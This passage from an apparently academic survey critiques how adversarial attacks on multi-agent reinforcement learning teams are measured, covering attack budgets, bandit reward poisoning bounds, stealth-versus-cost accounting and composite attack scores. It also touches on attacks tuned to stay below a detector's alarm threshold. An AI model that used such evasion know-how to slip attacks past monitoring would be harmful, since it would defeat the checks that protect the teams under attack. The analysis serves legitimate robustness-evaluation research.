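| Training computation | processor hours | once, until the target changes |
| Running computation | seconds per attacked step | every attacked step |
| Access and knowledge | a list (observations, actions, rewards, policy weights) | once, for as long as it lasts |

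Over $N$ attacked episodes, the total in any one unit is

$$C(N) = C_{\text{once}} + N\,c_{\text{episode}}.$$

Suppose one attack takes 100 hours to prepare and one minute of computation per episode, and another takes no preparation but seven minutes per episode. The second takes less total time for fewer than 1,000 episodes and the first takes less for more than 1,000, so a comparison needs to state the number of episodes, $N$.

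A survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), lists the computation required by several rules for choosing when to attack. The Strategically Timed rule needs one forward pass (a single evaluation of a neural network). Three other rules also need one forward pass, but one of them first needs several warm-up episodes, and the other two first need a trained model. Counting only forward passes therefore leaves out large differences in preparation.

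The ranking of attacks by running time can also change with the number of victims. Zhu and colleagues timed their own attack and two older ones. Their attack took about 0.6 seconds per attacked step with either two or four victims, while the older attacks took about 0.4 seconds with two victims and about 0.7 with four.

Some papers measure attack cost by adding quantities with different units. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who changes both actions and rewards while the agents are learning. Its cost is the number of changed actions plus the total absolute size of the reward changes, across all agents, steps and episodes. A changed action therefore counts as much as a reward change of one point. This is workable if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but multiplying all rewards by 10 would make the reward part of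 the cost ten times larger and leave the action part unchanged.

### Damage at different budgets

The usual way to compare attacks fairly is to give them the same budget, for example two victims and a maximum change of 0.1 per feature. Repeating the comparison at several budgets gives a curve of damage against budget.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of victims. Their attack, RTCA, searches at every time step for the agents whose actions matter most and falsifies the observations of those agents. They compared it with older attacks, including PAAD, which they adapted from single-agent research and which perturbed randomly chosen victims. These are the results for a QMIX team of eight agents on the StarCraft map 3s5z:

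| Victims per step | Win rate, RTCA | Return, RTCA | Extra loss per added victim, RTCA | Return, PAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 19.52 | | 19.52 |
| 1 | 32% | 16.35 | 3.17 | 18.19 |
| 2 | 0% | 12.70 | 3.65 | 13.23 |
| 4 | 0% | 10.26 | 1.22 | 10.58 |
| 6 | 0% | 9.14 | 0.56 | 8.37 |
| 8 | 0% | 9.13 | 0.01 | 8.26 |

Attacking more than two victims keeps lowering the team's return, though by less and less, but doesn't lower the win rate any further. RTCA did more damage than PAAD with one victim but less with six or eight, when choosing the victims carefully hardly matters any more. The same reversal occurred for a team trained with VDN. On this map, a paper would therefore rank RTCA first if it tested only one or two victims and PAAD first if it tested only eight.

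The number of victims per step also understates the access RTCA needs. RTCA changes victims from step to step, so an attacker who perturbs one agent at a time may still need access to all eight. An attack on one fixed agent, like the one by Lin and colleagues, needs access only to that agent. The usual tables count both as "one victim", so an evaluator should also report how many different agents the attack reaches.

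Zhou and Liu also varied the population size in RTCA's search, which keeps a population of candidate attacks and improves them by recombination. With one victim, raising the population from 10 to 1,000 increased the running time from 31 to 170 seconds and lowered the team's win rate from 39% to 29%. They ran 32 episodes per test, so that difference is about three battles and may be chance. With two victims, the win rate was 3% at both population sizes, so the extra computation added little or no damage.

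Measured damage sometimes falls as the attack budget grows, although the worst possible loss cannot fall. In Zhu and colleagues' tests against one training algorithm, for example, attacks on two or three agents worked best with a perturbation limit of about 0.06. An evaluator can correct for this by plotting the largest loss found at each budget or any lower one.

The range of perturbation budgets also matters. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou used a white-box attack to choose sensible budgets. They saw no point in budgets at which random noise does more harm than an attacker who knows the policy, because comparing attacks at those budgets reveals little about how well they are designed.

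### Budgets for each attacker and each step

Measuring cost by the number of victims assumes that every agent is equally hard to attack. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assigns a separate cost to each pair of attacker and victim. In its first simulation, which lasts five steps, two attackers deceive two victims about where they are on a ring of three locations. The first attacker's cost is 3 for attacking one victim and 2 for the other, while the second attacker's cost is 1 for either. Each victim pursues its own reward, so the damage is the fall in the sum of the victims' rewards.

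Each attacker had a budget of 10 for the whole game. The best attack left the victims with about 51% of their normal reward, while randomly chosen attacks left them with about 84%. But the second attacker's budget was exactly enough to attack both victims at all five steps. If one attacker is enough to deceive a victim, the budgets did not limit the attack, and the 51% figure measures the effect of this kind of attack with no limit.

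In a second simulation, the budgets were 0.8 and 0.5. They were refilled at every step, like a rechargeable battery, and any unspent budget was lost. The budget needed for an attack rose with the cube of the distance between attacker and victim, and spending less than that amount gave a proportional chance of success. The victims kept about 28% of their normal reward. The total budget available over five steps was 6.5, compared with 20 in the first simulation, but the smaller total doesn't show that the second attack was more efficient, because a unit of budget had a different effect in each simulation.

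A single budget for the whole episode is always at least as useful to the attacker as a budget that refills at each step and has the same total, provided each perturbation uses the same number of units under both. An attacker with 10 units for five steps can use 2 at each step, but can also save all 10 for the most important step. Papers that report "2 units per step" and "10 units per episode" are therefore testing different attackers.

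*Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a budget beyond which damage stops growing. Three victims move around a board of nine squares and lose reward if they enter a square occupied by one of two stationary attackers. The attackers can make themselves appear to be in a different square, which costs the number of rows plus the number of columns between the real and apparent positions. They share a budget that refills at every step.

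The researchers tried budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Damage increased with the budget up to 6, where it equalled the damage from the best disguises without any cost limit. A larger budget adds no damage because about 5 is enough for every possible pair of disguises. One attacker is in the centre, at most 2 from any square, and the other is in the middle of an edge, at most 3 from any square.

The curve levelled off because disguises could do no more damage, although the victims still had reward to lose. The best disguises left them with 39% of their normal reward, while an attack that deceived each victim separately, which a disguise can't do, left them with 16.7%. A flat curve therefore shows the limit of one type of attack, not necessarily the most damage the team could suffer. In the StarCraft experiment, by contrast, the win rates levelled off because they can't fall below zero.

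### Equal damage at unequal cost

Andam and colleagues studied how little an attacker needs to know. Their Align attack records a running team's observations and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. It then makes small changes to the observations so that the agents get conflicting views of the same situation. The attack uses no actions, rewards or policy weights.

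They report that 1,000 samples are enough for serious damage, compared with the millions that earlier methods such as c-MBA needed. A sample here is one step of the environment, so 1,000 samples is about 17 StarCraft battles of 60 steps. The comparison with c-MBA spans two papers with different attacks and assumptions, but their own experiment supports the same point more directly. They trained the Align attack on between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, on StarCraft, foraging and warehouse tasks. The return loss was about the same across this range, so $D$ alone does not show how much data an attack used.

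An attacker sometimes doesn't need even 1,000 samples. The second attack, Hadamard, collects none and pushes the agents' observations in unrelated directions according to a fixed pattern. On most foraging tasks in which agents see only their surroundings, it did at least as much damage as Align. On several StarCraft maps, it did hardly more damage than random noise.

Align needs few samples but is demanding in some other ways. The attacker has to read the whole team's observations and, in the main experiments, also alters all of them at every step. On one foraging task, the attack made episodes up to 227% longer, so the attacker had to act on more than three times as many steps as an ordinary episode contains. The share of steps attacked doesn't show this increase because it was 100% throughout. In StarCraft, a strong attack can end a battle early, so the number of attacked steps can fall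 even when the share stays the same.

### When the cost does not grow with the team

Theorists have worked out how attack cost grows for one family of problems, multi-armed bandits. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ options, called arms, and must learn from experience which is best. Each arm gives a random reward with an unknown average. In the cooperative version, $M$ agents each choose an arm in each of $T$ rounds and share all the rewards they observe.

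In *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who falsifies the rewards that some agents observe to promote a target arm, which may be the worst one. The cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. An attack succeeds if the share of rounds in which any agent chooses another arm and the cost per round both shrink towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

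They proved that attacking a single agent is enough when all agents have the same arms and use a standard learning rule called CO-UCB. With high probability, the cost is at most

$$\frac{\alpha \ln T}{2\Delta_0^2}\sum_{k<K}(\Delta_k + \Delta_0) + \text{a smaller term}.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how much the agents explore, $\Delta_k$ is how much better arm $k$ really is than the target arm $K$, and $\Delta_0$ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses. The sum has $K-1$ terms, so the bound grows in proportion to $K\log T$. The number of agents, $M$, does not appear in the bound.

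The bound grows slowly because agents rarely return to an arm that looks bad. Once the attacker has made an arm look worse than the target, the whole team tries it only about $\log T$ times, so the attacker has few genuine rewards to counteract. The attacker doesn't have to deceive each agent separately, since the agents pass the false rewards on to one another.

A slowly growing cost can still be large. With 20 arms, 20 agents, 100,000 rounds, $\alpha = 10$ and $\Delta_0 = 0.05$ (settings from Zuo and colleagues' experiments with agents that have different arms), the bound is about 1.1 million points if the other arms are on average 2.5 points better than the target. That is 0.56 points for each of the team's two million choices. Ten times as many rounds would raise the bound by only a fifth, and doubling the number of agents wouldn't raise it at all.

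The true minimum cost may be much lower. For a single agent with a similar learning rule, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that the cost of a successful attack must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log T}$, and gives an attack that nearly achieves this bound.

The cost can also be much higher if the agents have different arms. Suppose the attacker wants agent 1 to choose arm 3, but agent 2 has only arms 1 and 2. Agent 2 must keep choosing those arms and sharing their genuine rewards, so the attacker has to keep falsifying those rewards. Zuo and colleagues proved that the cost then grows in proportion to $T$.

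These results apply to agents that are still learning, not to the frozen teams in most attack experiments. A false reward stays in a learning agent's records and affects its actions for the rest of the run. A frozen policy doesn't learn from false observations, so an attacker must supply them in every episode to keep doing damage.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that the usual cost measure assumes an attacker who can alter any genuine reward in any round, by any amount. Someone attacking a restaurant recommender can't change real customers' ratings, but can open fake accounts and add new ones. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure the number of fake ratings and their total distance from the true averages separately. If an attacker adds 100 one-star ratings, the total distance is 300 for a restaurant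 with a true average of four stars and 100 for one with an average of two. Opening 100 accounts takes the same work in both cases, so the number of ratings is the better measure of effort.

### Whether budgets can be compared

Two attacks can change observations by the same total amount without having equal budgets. Suppose one attack changes the observations of each of five agents by 0.02 and another changes those of one agent by 0.1, so both total 0.1. If an agent switches actions only when its input changes by more than 0.05, the first attack changes no actions and the second changes one. If a change of 0.01 is enough, the first attack changes five actions and the second still changes only one.

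The bound on safety cost by Zhu and colleagues might seem to offer an exchange rate. For one attacked step it is proportional to $m^2\epsilon$, with $m$ victims and a perturbation limit of $\epsilon$, so twice as many victims would be worth four times the perturbation. But an upper bound doesn't show how much harm an attack actually does. In their tests on the robot-hand task, with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.06, going from one victim to three multiplied the rise in safety cost as follows:

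| Training algorithm | Rise with one victim | Rise with three victims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 40.4 | 63.7 | 1.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 8.4 | 19.9 | 2.4 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 8.3 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| WCMASAC | 6.0 | 19.1 | 3.2 |

The bound allows a ratio of 9. The measured ratios are between 1.6 and 3.2 and depend on the team, so no single rate converts the number of victims into perturbation size.

An attacker who knows more about the team can also do more damage without perturbing more agents or using larger perturbations. Andam and colleagues ran the Hadamard attack on randomly chosen victims and on victims selected with the Align network, with the same number of victims and the same perturbation limit. Selection increased the damage by an average of 11.5% of the clean return on foraging tasks and by about 6% on warehouse and StarCraft tasks. However, the second attacker had also recorded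 the team's observations and trained a network, and neither the victim count nor the perturbation limit includes that work.

Access to policy weights is the hardest part of attack cost to quantify. Andam and colleagues point out that stealing the weights could itself count as a successful attack, since they are often valuable trade secrets. White-box experiments usually leave the theft out of the attack cost. Listing what the attacker must have is less misleading here than giving a number.

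Different kinds of attack budget can be compared if we know what resources each one requires, such as the hours needed to break into each device. Otherwise, it is safer to report each kind separately and to vary one while holding the others fixed.

### Counting the same saving twice

Papers often treat the same feature of an attack as reducing both the attacker's effort and the chance of detection. Zhou and Liu restrict most of their tests to one or two victims because attacks on fewer agents are harder to detect, although the number of victims is also a measure of effort. Andam and colleagues write that attacking every agent may take a lot of resources and make the attack less stealthy, and that collecting less data improves stealth and reduces the storage and training needed. The 2024 survey likewise describes attacking a few well-chosen steps as a way to avoid detection and save computation.

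These claims may each be true, but using them together to score an attack can count the same fact twice. This happens when an evaluator gives an attack one point for low cost and another for high stealth, both because it has a single victim. It also happens when a norm is used to measure stealth and the limit on that norm is counted as the attacker's budget.

One way to separate cost from stealth is to ask whether the attacker would still have to spend resources on an item if nobody ever watched the team. If so, the item is a cost. If the attacker would then have no reason to economise on it, it belongs under stealth.

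Computation costs the attacker something whether or not a detector is running, because processors use electricity either way. So does breaking into another agent's sensor. Perturbation size usually isn't a cost in this sense. Once an attacker can edit an observation in software, adding 0.3 takes no more effort than adding 0.1, and the only reason to prefer 0.1 is that someone might notice the larger change. Zhu and colleagues justify their limit on perturbation size by stealth, since it keeps the false readings within the range of ordinary sensor errors. Size can be a cost in a physical attack such as radio interference, where a stronger signal uses more power.

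Some factors affect both cost and stealth. Attacking four agents instead of one raises the cost, because the attacker must break into three more devices, and it may also reduce stealth by setting off more alarms. An evaluator can include both effects without double counting by entering the number of devices under cost and the measured detection rate under stealth. The two figures may well rise together, but they measure different things. Measuring the detection rate also avoids assuming that fewer or smaller changes are always harder to detect. The comparison of AMCA with the attack by Lin and colleagues contradicts that assumption.

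Attack cost and stealth should also be measured separately for data collection. Recording 100,000 steps takes more time and storage than recording 1,000, even if nobody is watching, and this counts toward attack cost. The risk of being noticed while recording belongs under stealth, but a detector that monitors the agents' actions can't measure it, because the agents behave normally until the attack begins. An evaluator would have to test whether the team's operators can spot the eavesdropping.

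## Adding damage, stealth and cost into one weighted score

A weighted score reduces the three measurements of an attack to one number, so that an evaluator can rank any two attacks. Niu and colleagues call theirs the Adversarial Efficacy Function:

$$E = \alpha D + \beta S - \gamma C.$$

Here $D$ is the return loss, $S$ the stealth and $C$ the attack cost, and the positive weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each counts. Niu and colleagues also use $\gamma$ for the discount factor in the returns used to compute $D$. The value 0.99 in their settings is the discount factor, not the weight on cost.

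For $m$ hostile agents, stealth and cost are

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{K_i + \varepsilon}, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t x_t.$$

$K_i$ is agent $i$'s KL divergence from normal behaviour over a whole episode. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and Niu and colleagues require only that it be very small. As before, $x_t$ is 1 if the attack strikes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_t$ is the cost of that strike.

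Suppose an attack by one agent has a return loss of 6, a divergence of 0.5 and a cost of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and all three weights equal to 1, its stealth is about 2 and its score is $6 + 2 - 2 = 6$.

### Scoring one step at a time

Niu and colleagues also derive a rule for which steps are worth attacking. They treat the return loss as a sum of separate losses $g_t$, one for each step attacked. They treat exposure in the same way, as a sum $\Delta$ of amounts $\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the logarithm of how much likelier the agent's action is under attack than in normal play. It can be negative for a single action, but its average is the divergence for that step, which can't be. Finally, they assume that every extra unit of exposure lowers stealth by at least some constant $k > 0$:

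$$S(\Delta_2) - S(\Delta_1) \ge k(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) \quad \text{whenever } \Delta_1 \ge \Delta_2.$$

Now take an attack that strikes at every step, and remove the strike at step $t$. The damage term falls by $\alpha g_t$, the stealth term rises by at least $\beta k\delta_t$, and the saving in cost adds $\gamma c_t$. The score therefore changes by at least $-\Phi_t$, where

$$\Phi_t = \alpha g_t - \beta k\delta_t - \gamma c_t.$$

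If $\Phi_t$ is negative, the strike does too little damage to justify its exposure and cost, and removing it raises the score. For example, with all weights equal to 1, a strike with $g_t = 0.5$, $k\delta_t = 0.2$ and $c_t = 0.4$ has $\Phi_t = -0.1$.

Three theorems use these ideas to rank the collective, disguised and spied attacks, in which the hostile agents misbehave at every step, misbehave together at some steps, or switch independently:

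- Hostile agents that share their observations can do at least as much damage as agents that don't, because they can always ignore the extra information.
- The disguised attack scores at least as high as the collective one if it strikes only at steps where $\Phi_t$ is positive.
- The spied attack scores at least as high as the disguised one if each agent strikes only when its own version of $\Phi$ is positive.

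### Where the ranking can fail

The theorem on sharing observations applies to the best possible policies, but a trained attacker may use the extra information badly. The theorem also covers only damage, not the weighted score.

The other two theorems depend on adding up losses from single steps. In the earlier example of a team with two chances to open a door, disrupting one step alone causes no loss, so $\Phi$ is negative at both steps if strikes have any cost. The rule therefore removes both strikes, which together would have done 10 points of damage.

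The theorem on disguised attacks also needs a stronger condition than the one it states. An attack that never strikes meets the requirement to strike "only" where $\Phi_t$ is positive, but it gives up every worthwhile strike. The proof works if the attack strikes at every step where $\Phi_t$ is positive and at no others.

For the spied attack, the proof counts the strikes that the agents drop when they start deciding separately, but not the ones they add. The attacks that Niu and colleagues tested can add strikes. In the disguised attack, the agents strike if the average of their forecasts is above a threshold, while in the spied attack each agent compares its own forecast with the threshold. If two agents have forecasts of −0.1 and −0.7 and the threshold is −0.3, their average of −0.4 is too low for a joint strike, but the first agent strikes when it decides alone.

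A positive $\Phi$ doesn't guarantee that such an extra strike raises the score, because $k$ is the slowest rate at which exposure lowers stealth. The real fall can be far greater. There may not even be a suitable $k$. The assumption implies that $S(\Delta) \le S(0) - k\Delta$, so stealth would become negative once exposure exceeded $S(0)/k$. But $S$ is an average of positive numbers, so $k$ can exist only if exposure has an upper limit $\Delta_{\max}$. For a single hostile agent, the largest possible value is

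$$k = \frac{1}{(\Delta_{\max} + \varepsilon)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a limit of 10, $k$ is about 0.01. With equal weights, a first strike that does one point of damage, adds one unit of exposure and costs nothing has a $\Phi$ of 0.99, so it passes the rule. But stealth falls from 1,000 to about 1, and the score drops by 998.

Exposure has a limit if episodes have a maximum length and the normal policy gives every available action at least some probability $p$, because each step adds at most $\ln(1/p)$ on average. If $p$ is 0.001 and an episode lasts 60 steps, the limit is 414 and $k$ is about 0.000006, so exposure hardly affects $\Phi$. If the normal policy always takes the action it rates highest, exposure has no limit and $k$ is undefined.

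Niu and colleagues see strong agreement between their experiments and the theory, but the experiments don't test the ranking of scores. A learned forecast of how much the attacker's expected reward is about to rise determines when the attacks occur, and it leaves out exposure and cost. The researchers also don't report values for the weights or the score. The collective attack had the highest attacker reward and the spied attack the lowest exposure, so either could score higher, depending on the weights.

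### Doing nothing gets the highest score

The score has a more basic problem. An "attacker" that behaves normally throughout has a divergence of zero, so its stealth is $1/\varepsilon$. Here are three invented attacks, each by one hostile agent, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and all weights equal to 1:

| Attack | Return loss $D$ | Divergence $K$ | Stealth $S$ | Cost $C$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
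| Heavy | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Light | 2 | 0.1 | 9.90 | 1 | 10.90 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Doing nothing scores about 90 times as high as the attack. A StarCraft team has roughly 20 points of return to lose, so at these weights an attack on it could outscore doing nothing only if its divergence were below about 0.00002. Any attack that visibly changes the team's behaviour has a divergence far above that. The definition favours a small $\varepsilon$, but reducing it only raises the score for doing nothing.

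With several hostile agents, one idle agent is enough to produce much of this effect, because $S$ averages the inverse divergences. If one of four agents behaves normally, $S$ is at least 250, however strangely the others behave. Two agents with divergences of 0 and 2 have a stealth of about 500, while two agents with a divergence of 1 each have a stealth of about 1, although the total divergence is 2 in both cases. The theorems don't account for this either, because they treat stealth as a function of total exposure.

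The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, says that adding up measures is valid only if the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the rest, a condition called preference independence. Damage, stealth and cost don't meet this condition, because stealth is valuable to an attacker only if the attack does damage. A sum gives the same credit for stealth whether or not it does.

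### Units and weights can reverse the order

Excluding the idle attacker, the light attack ranks first in the table and the heavy attack ranks last. Suppose the task's designers multiply all rewards by 10, which doesn't change how the team plays. The return losses become 100, 60 and 20, and the scores become 94.25, 60.00 and 28.90, which reverses the ranking.

Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the score as raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10. A weight of 1 therefore has no meaning until we know the units of the quantity it multiplies, and "equal weights" are not a neutral choice. In the original units, much smaller changes to $\alpha$ are enough to change the ranking:

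| Weight on return loss, $\alpha$ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 1.44 | light, medium, heavy |
| 1.44 to 1.83 | light, heavy, medium |
| 1.83 to 2.23 | heavy, light, medium |
| above 2.23 | heavy, medium, light |

The three attacks have four different rankings as the weight $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 2.5, so an evaluator who publishes only one ranking has in effect picked the winner by setting $\alpha$.

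The same thing happens with real data. The OECD's handbook ranks 23 countries on technological achievement using five common methods for setting the weights. Norway comes fifth with one method and sixteenth with another, but Finland is first, or joint first, with all five. Publishing the ranking under several sets of weights therefore shows readers which positions depend on the weights.

The weights in a sum are rates of exchange, as the OECD explains, though people tend to misread them as measures of importance. If the weight on damage, $\alpha$, is 1 and the weight on cost, $\gamma$, is 2, then two extra points of damage offset one extra unit of cost. An evaluator can check whether a set of weights is sensible by asking whether anyone would accept the exchanges it implies.

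### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to give stealth an upper limit, for example with $S = 1/(1+K)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The scores in the table become 4.2 for the heavy attack, 4.67 for the medium one, 1.91 for the light one and 1 for doing nothing. The idle attacker is now last, as it should be. However, this formula is the original one with $\varepsilon = 1$, so a constant meant only to prevent division by zero has changed the top-ranked attack from light to medium, even though the weights are the same. The ranking also still depends on the reward units, since multiplying all rewards by 10 puts the heavy attack first again.

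It also helps to subtract 1 from this bounded stealth, which turns the term into a penalty for standing out. Making no attack then scores 0, and a positive score means that an attack is better than none at the chosen weights. An evaluator with a detector can instead use its detection rate at a stated false alarm rate as the penalty.

Another option is to set $S = -k\Delta$, which makes the penalty proportional to exposure. If losses and exposure add up over steps, the score is exactly the sum of $\Phi_t$ over the attacked steps, and a positive $\Phi_t$ justifies a strike. But the penalty has no lower limit, so a single action that the normal policy would never take gives the attack a score of minus infinity.

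An evaluator could instead keep the original formula and require a minimum return loss. This excludes the idle attacker but favours attacks that only just meet the requirement. With a minimum of 2 points, the light attack still has the highest score. An attack with the same loss and cost but a divergence of 0.01 would score almost 92. To allow for sampling error, the lower end of the loss's confidence interval should be at or above the minimum.

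Normalising the terms solves the problem of units. One method is min-max, the 0-to-1 rescaling that Gorsane and colleagues apply to returns. The OECD warns that extreme values can distort the result, and the idle attacker is about as extreme as a value can be. These are the scores from the invented table after min-max rescaling of $D$, $S$ and $C$, again with equal weights:

| Attack | Three real attacks only | With the idle attacker included |
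|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Light | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| None | not included | 1.00 |

Including an attacker that does nothing reverses the ranking of the medium and light attacks, although neither attack has changed. The idle attacker widens the stealth scale so much that the three real attacks all score close to zero on stealth.

Fixed ranges avoid this. The evaluator can divide the return loss by the clean return minus a stated floor, use a detection rate for stealth, and divide the cost by a stated budget. This makes the weights easier to interpret. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and a detection penalty of 0.5, certain detection cancels out a normalized return loss of 0.5. But the ranges also act as weights, because doubling the budget halves the influence of cost.

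Multiplying the terms is a more thorough change. The OECD compares two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scoring 6 on all four measures. Both average 6, but the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 2.14 for the first and 6 for the second. One excellent score therefore can't fully make up for three poor ones. If an attack's score is $D \times S$, doing nothing scores $0 \times 1{,}000 = 0$. Changing the units of reward multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

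A product needs bounded stealth too, however. Suppose a hostile agent misbehaves with a small probability $\eta$ at each step and acts normally otherwise. To a good approximation, its return loss is proportional to $\eta$ and its divergence to $\eta^2$. With the original stealth formula, the product is

$$D \times S \approx \frac{a\eta}{b\eta^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the team and the attack. It is largest when $b\eta^2 = \varepsilon$, which means that the winner is the attack whose divergence equals $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the best attack in this family has a divergence of about 0.001 for any team, however little damage it does.

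With a product, better stealth also lowers the score when an attack accidentally helps the team, because $D$ is then negative. Dividing by cost gives an idle attacker a score of 0/0, which is undefined.

### A composite score in use

*WMAttack* puts a composite score to practical use. Its system searches for the attack settings that do most harm to single agents, which play Atari games or control simulated robots with the help of a learned model of their environment. It scores each candidate by

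$$U = D_n + 0.25F - 0.15\ln(1+T) - 0.05V.$$

$D_n$ is the return loss and $V$ is the standard deviation of the attacked returns, both divided by $\lvert J_{\text{clean}}\rvert + 1$. $F$ is the share of decisions the attack changes, and $T$ is the time it takes to evaluate the candidate.

This formula has no term for stealth. An attack scores higher for changing the agent's actions, which would usually lower its score in the Adversarial Efficacy Function. Changing every decision adds as much utility as a normalised return loss of 0.25. In the game Freeway, the best attack changed 52% of the agent's decisions without lowering the agent's return, and the $F$ term still added 0.13 to the attack's utility.

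The weights make the trade-offs explicit. Doubling the run time of a slow attack lowers its utility by about 0.10, so the attack has to remove roughly another tenth of the clean return to compensate. Because the score uses the logarithm of run time, switching from seconds to minutes shifts the scores of all slow attacks by nearly the same amount and hardly affects their ranking.

Zero is not a meaningful dividing line on this scale, because the unit used for $T$ affects whether a utility is positive or negative. On Atari, *WMAttack* had an average utility of 0.430, compared with −0.132 and −0.163 for two rival search methods. The paper takes the positive figure as a sign that the damage justifies the cost of the search. But the published figures fit a $T$ measured in seconds, and measuring it in minutes would raise utilities by more than 0.5, making all three averages positive.

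One of the paper's measures of efficiency, the share of searches that reach 90% of their final best utility, also fails when that utility is negative. 90% of a negative number is higher than the number itself, so these searches can't reach the threshold, however quickly they find a good attack. For IRIS, one of the agents under attack, the average utility was −0.214, and 90% of that is about −0.193. The share for IRIS was 0%, although the attacks caused an average normalised loss of 0.550.

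Another difficulty is that $T$ includes the evaluator's time as well as the attacker's. Running the same attack for more episodes gives a more reliable estimate of the damage, but it also increases $T$ and lowers the utility. This may explain an odd result in the paper's tests of the system's components. Between the first round and the final result, the full system's average utility fell from 0.397 to 0.020, while the return loss fell only from 0.770 to 0.665 and the share of changed decisions stayed almost the same. The remaining drop of about 0.27 must come from run time and variability, and a run time about six times as long would account for it. Using the time per episode would remove this problem.

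One game, PrivateEye, raises the Atari averages considerably, with a normalised loss of 7.146 and a utility of 5.984. Without it, the average loss falls from 1.034 to 0.789 and the average utility from 0.430 to 0.208. The advantage over the rival methods doesn't depend on PrivateEye, though, since *WMAttack* found the largest loss in 24 of the 26 games.

The attack with the highest utility is often not the most damaging one. *WMAttack* tried four types of attack on each Atari game and published the best-scoring setting of each type. In 13 of the 26 games, another type did more damage than the winner. These are four of the larger differences:

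| Game | Loss, highest-utility attack | Utility | Loss, most damaging attack | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown | 0.709 | 0.196 | 0.890 | 0.084 |
| MsPacman | 0.697 | 0.193 | 0.837 | 0.170 |
| Hero | 0.643 | 0.229 | 0.772 | 0.157 |
| BattleZone | 0.710 | 0.106 | 0.803 | −0.052 |

The highest-utility attack may well be the right choice for someone with little computing time, but it understates the damage that the search has already found for someone who wants to know how badly the agent can fail. An evaluator can use the utility to guide the search and still report the largest loss from all the attacks the search tried.

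### When a single number is worth having

A composite score is easiest to justify in an automated search, which has to keep some candidates and drop others at every round and so needs a rule for trading one measurement against another. On Atari, *WMAttack* found more than twice as much average damage as random search did, but took 106 minutes per game compared with 73. Both methods used the same utility formula, so the difference is evidence for the search method, not for the formula.

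A weighted sum is also easy to inspect. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that people can state their priorities as percentages and see how the score uses them. Someone who picks a favourite from three columns of results is also weighing damage against stealth and cost, but nobody else can check how. The OECD accepts that weights are value judgements with no objective method behind them, and considers a composite defensible if the whole process is open. For an attack score, this means publishing the weights, the units, every constant such as $\varepsilon$, and the separate measurements, so that readers can apply their own weights.

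An attack is dominated if another attack does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. When all the weights are positive, a dominated attack can never get the highest score, because the attack that dominates it always scores higher. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses this classical result in its proofs. The result doesn't rule out the idle attacker, because no attack can beat it on stealth or cost.

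The reverse isn't true, because some attacks that no other attack dominates can't win a weighted sum with any weights. Suppose damage and stealth both run from 0 to 10, and three attacks have these values:

| Attack | Damage | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

If damage has weight $w$ and stealth has weight $1-w$, attacks X, Y and Z score $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. Either X or Z always scores at least 5, so Y never ranks first. Yet Y may worry a defender most, because it is the only one of the three that does damage and is also hard to notice. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) gives this weakness of weighted scores as one reason to compare undominated options directly. Its other reason is that such comparisons usually don't depend on the scale of each measure.

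Some single-number scores can select Y. The Chebyshev score, for example, takes an attack's shortfall from an ideal point on each measure, multiplies it by that measure's weight, and keeps only the largest result. A lower score is better. If the ideal is 10 for both damage and stealth and both weights are 1, X and Z score 10 and Y scores 6, so Y is selected. The idle attacker would also score 10 despite its perfect stealth, because it falls the full 10 points short on damage. The evaluator still has to choose the scales, the weights and the ideal point.

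## Maximum damage under a detection limit, and trade-off curves

A weighted score requires the evaluator to decide how much damage matters relative to stealth. The evaluator can avoid that decision by setting a limit on detectability and looking for the most damage an attack can do within it. Kazari and colleagues did this in 2023 to test their detector, in which teammates watch each other and raise an alarm when an agent's normality score falls below a threshold.

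### The largest loss above the alarm threshold

They consider an attacker who controls one agent and knows both the detector and its thresholds. They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if the victim's expected score stays at or above every observer's threshold at every step. The worst such attack solves

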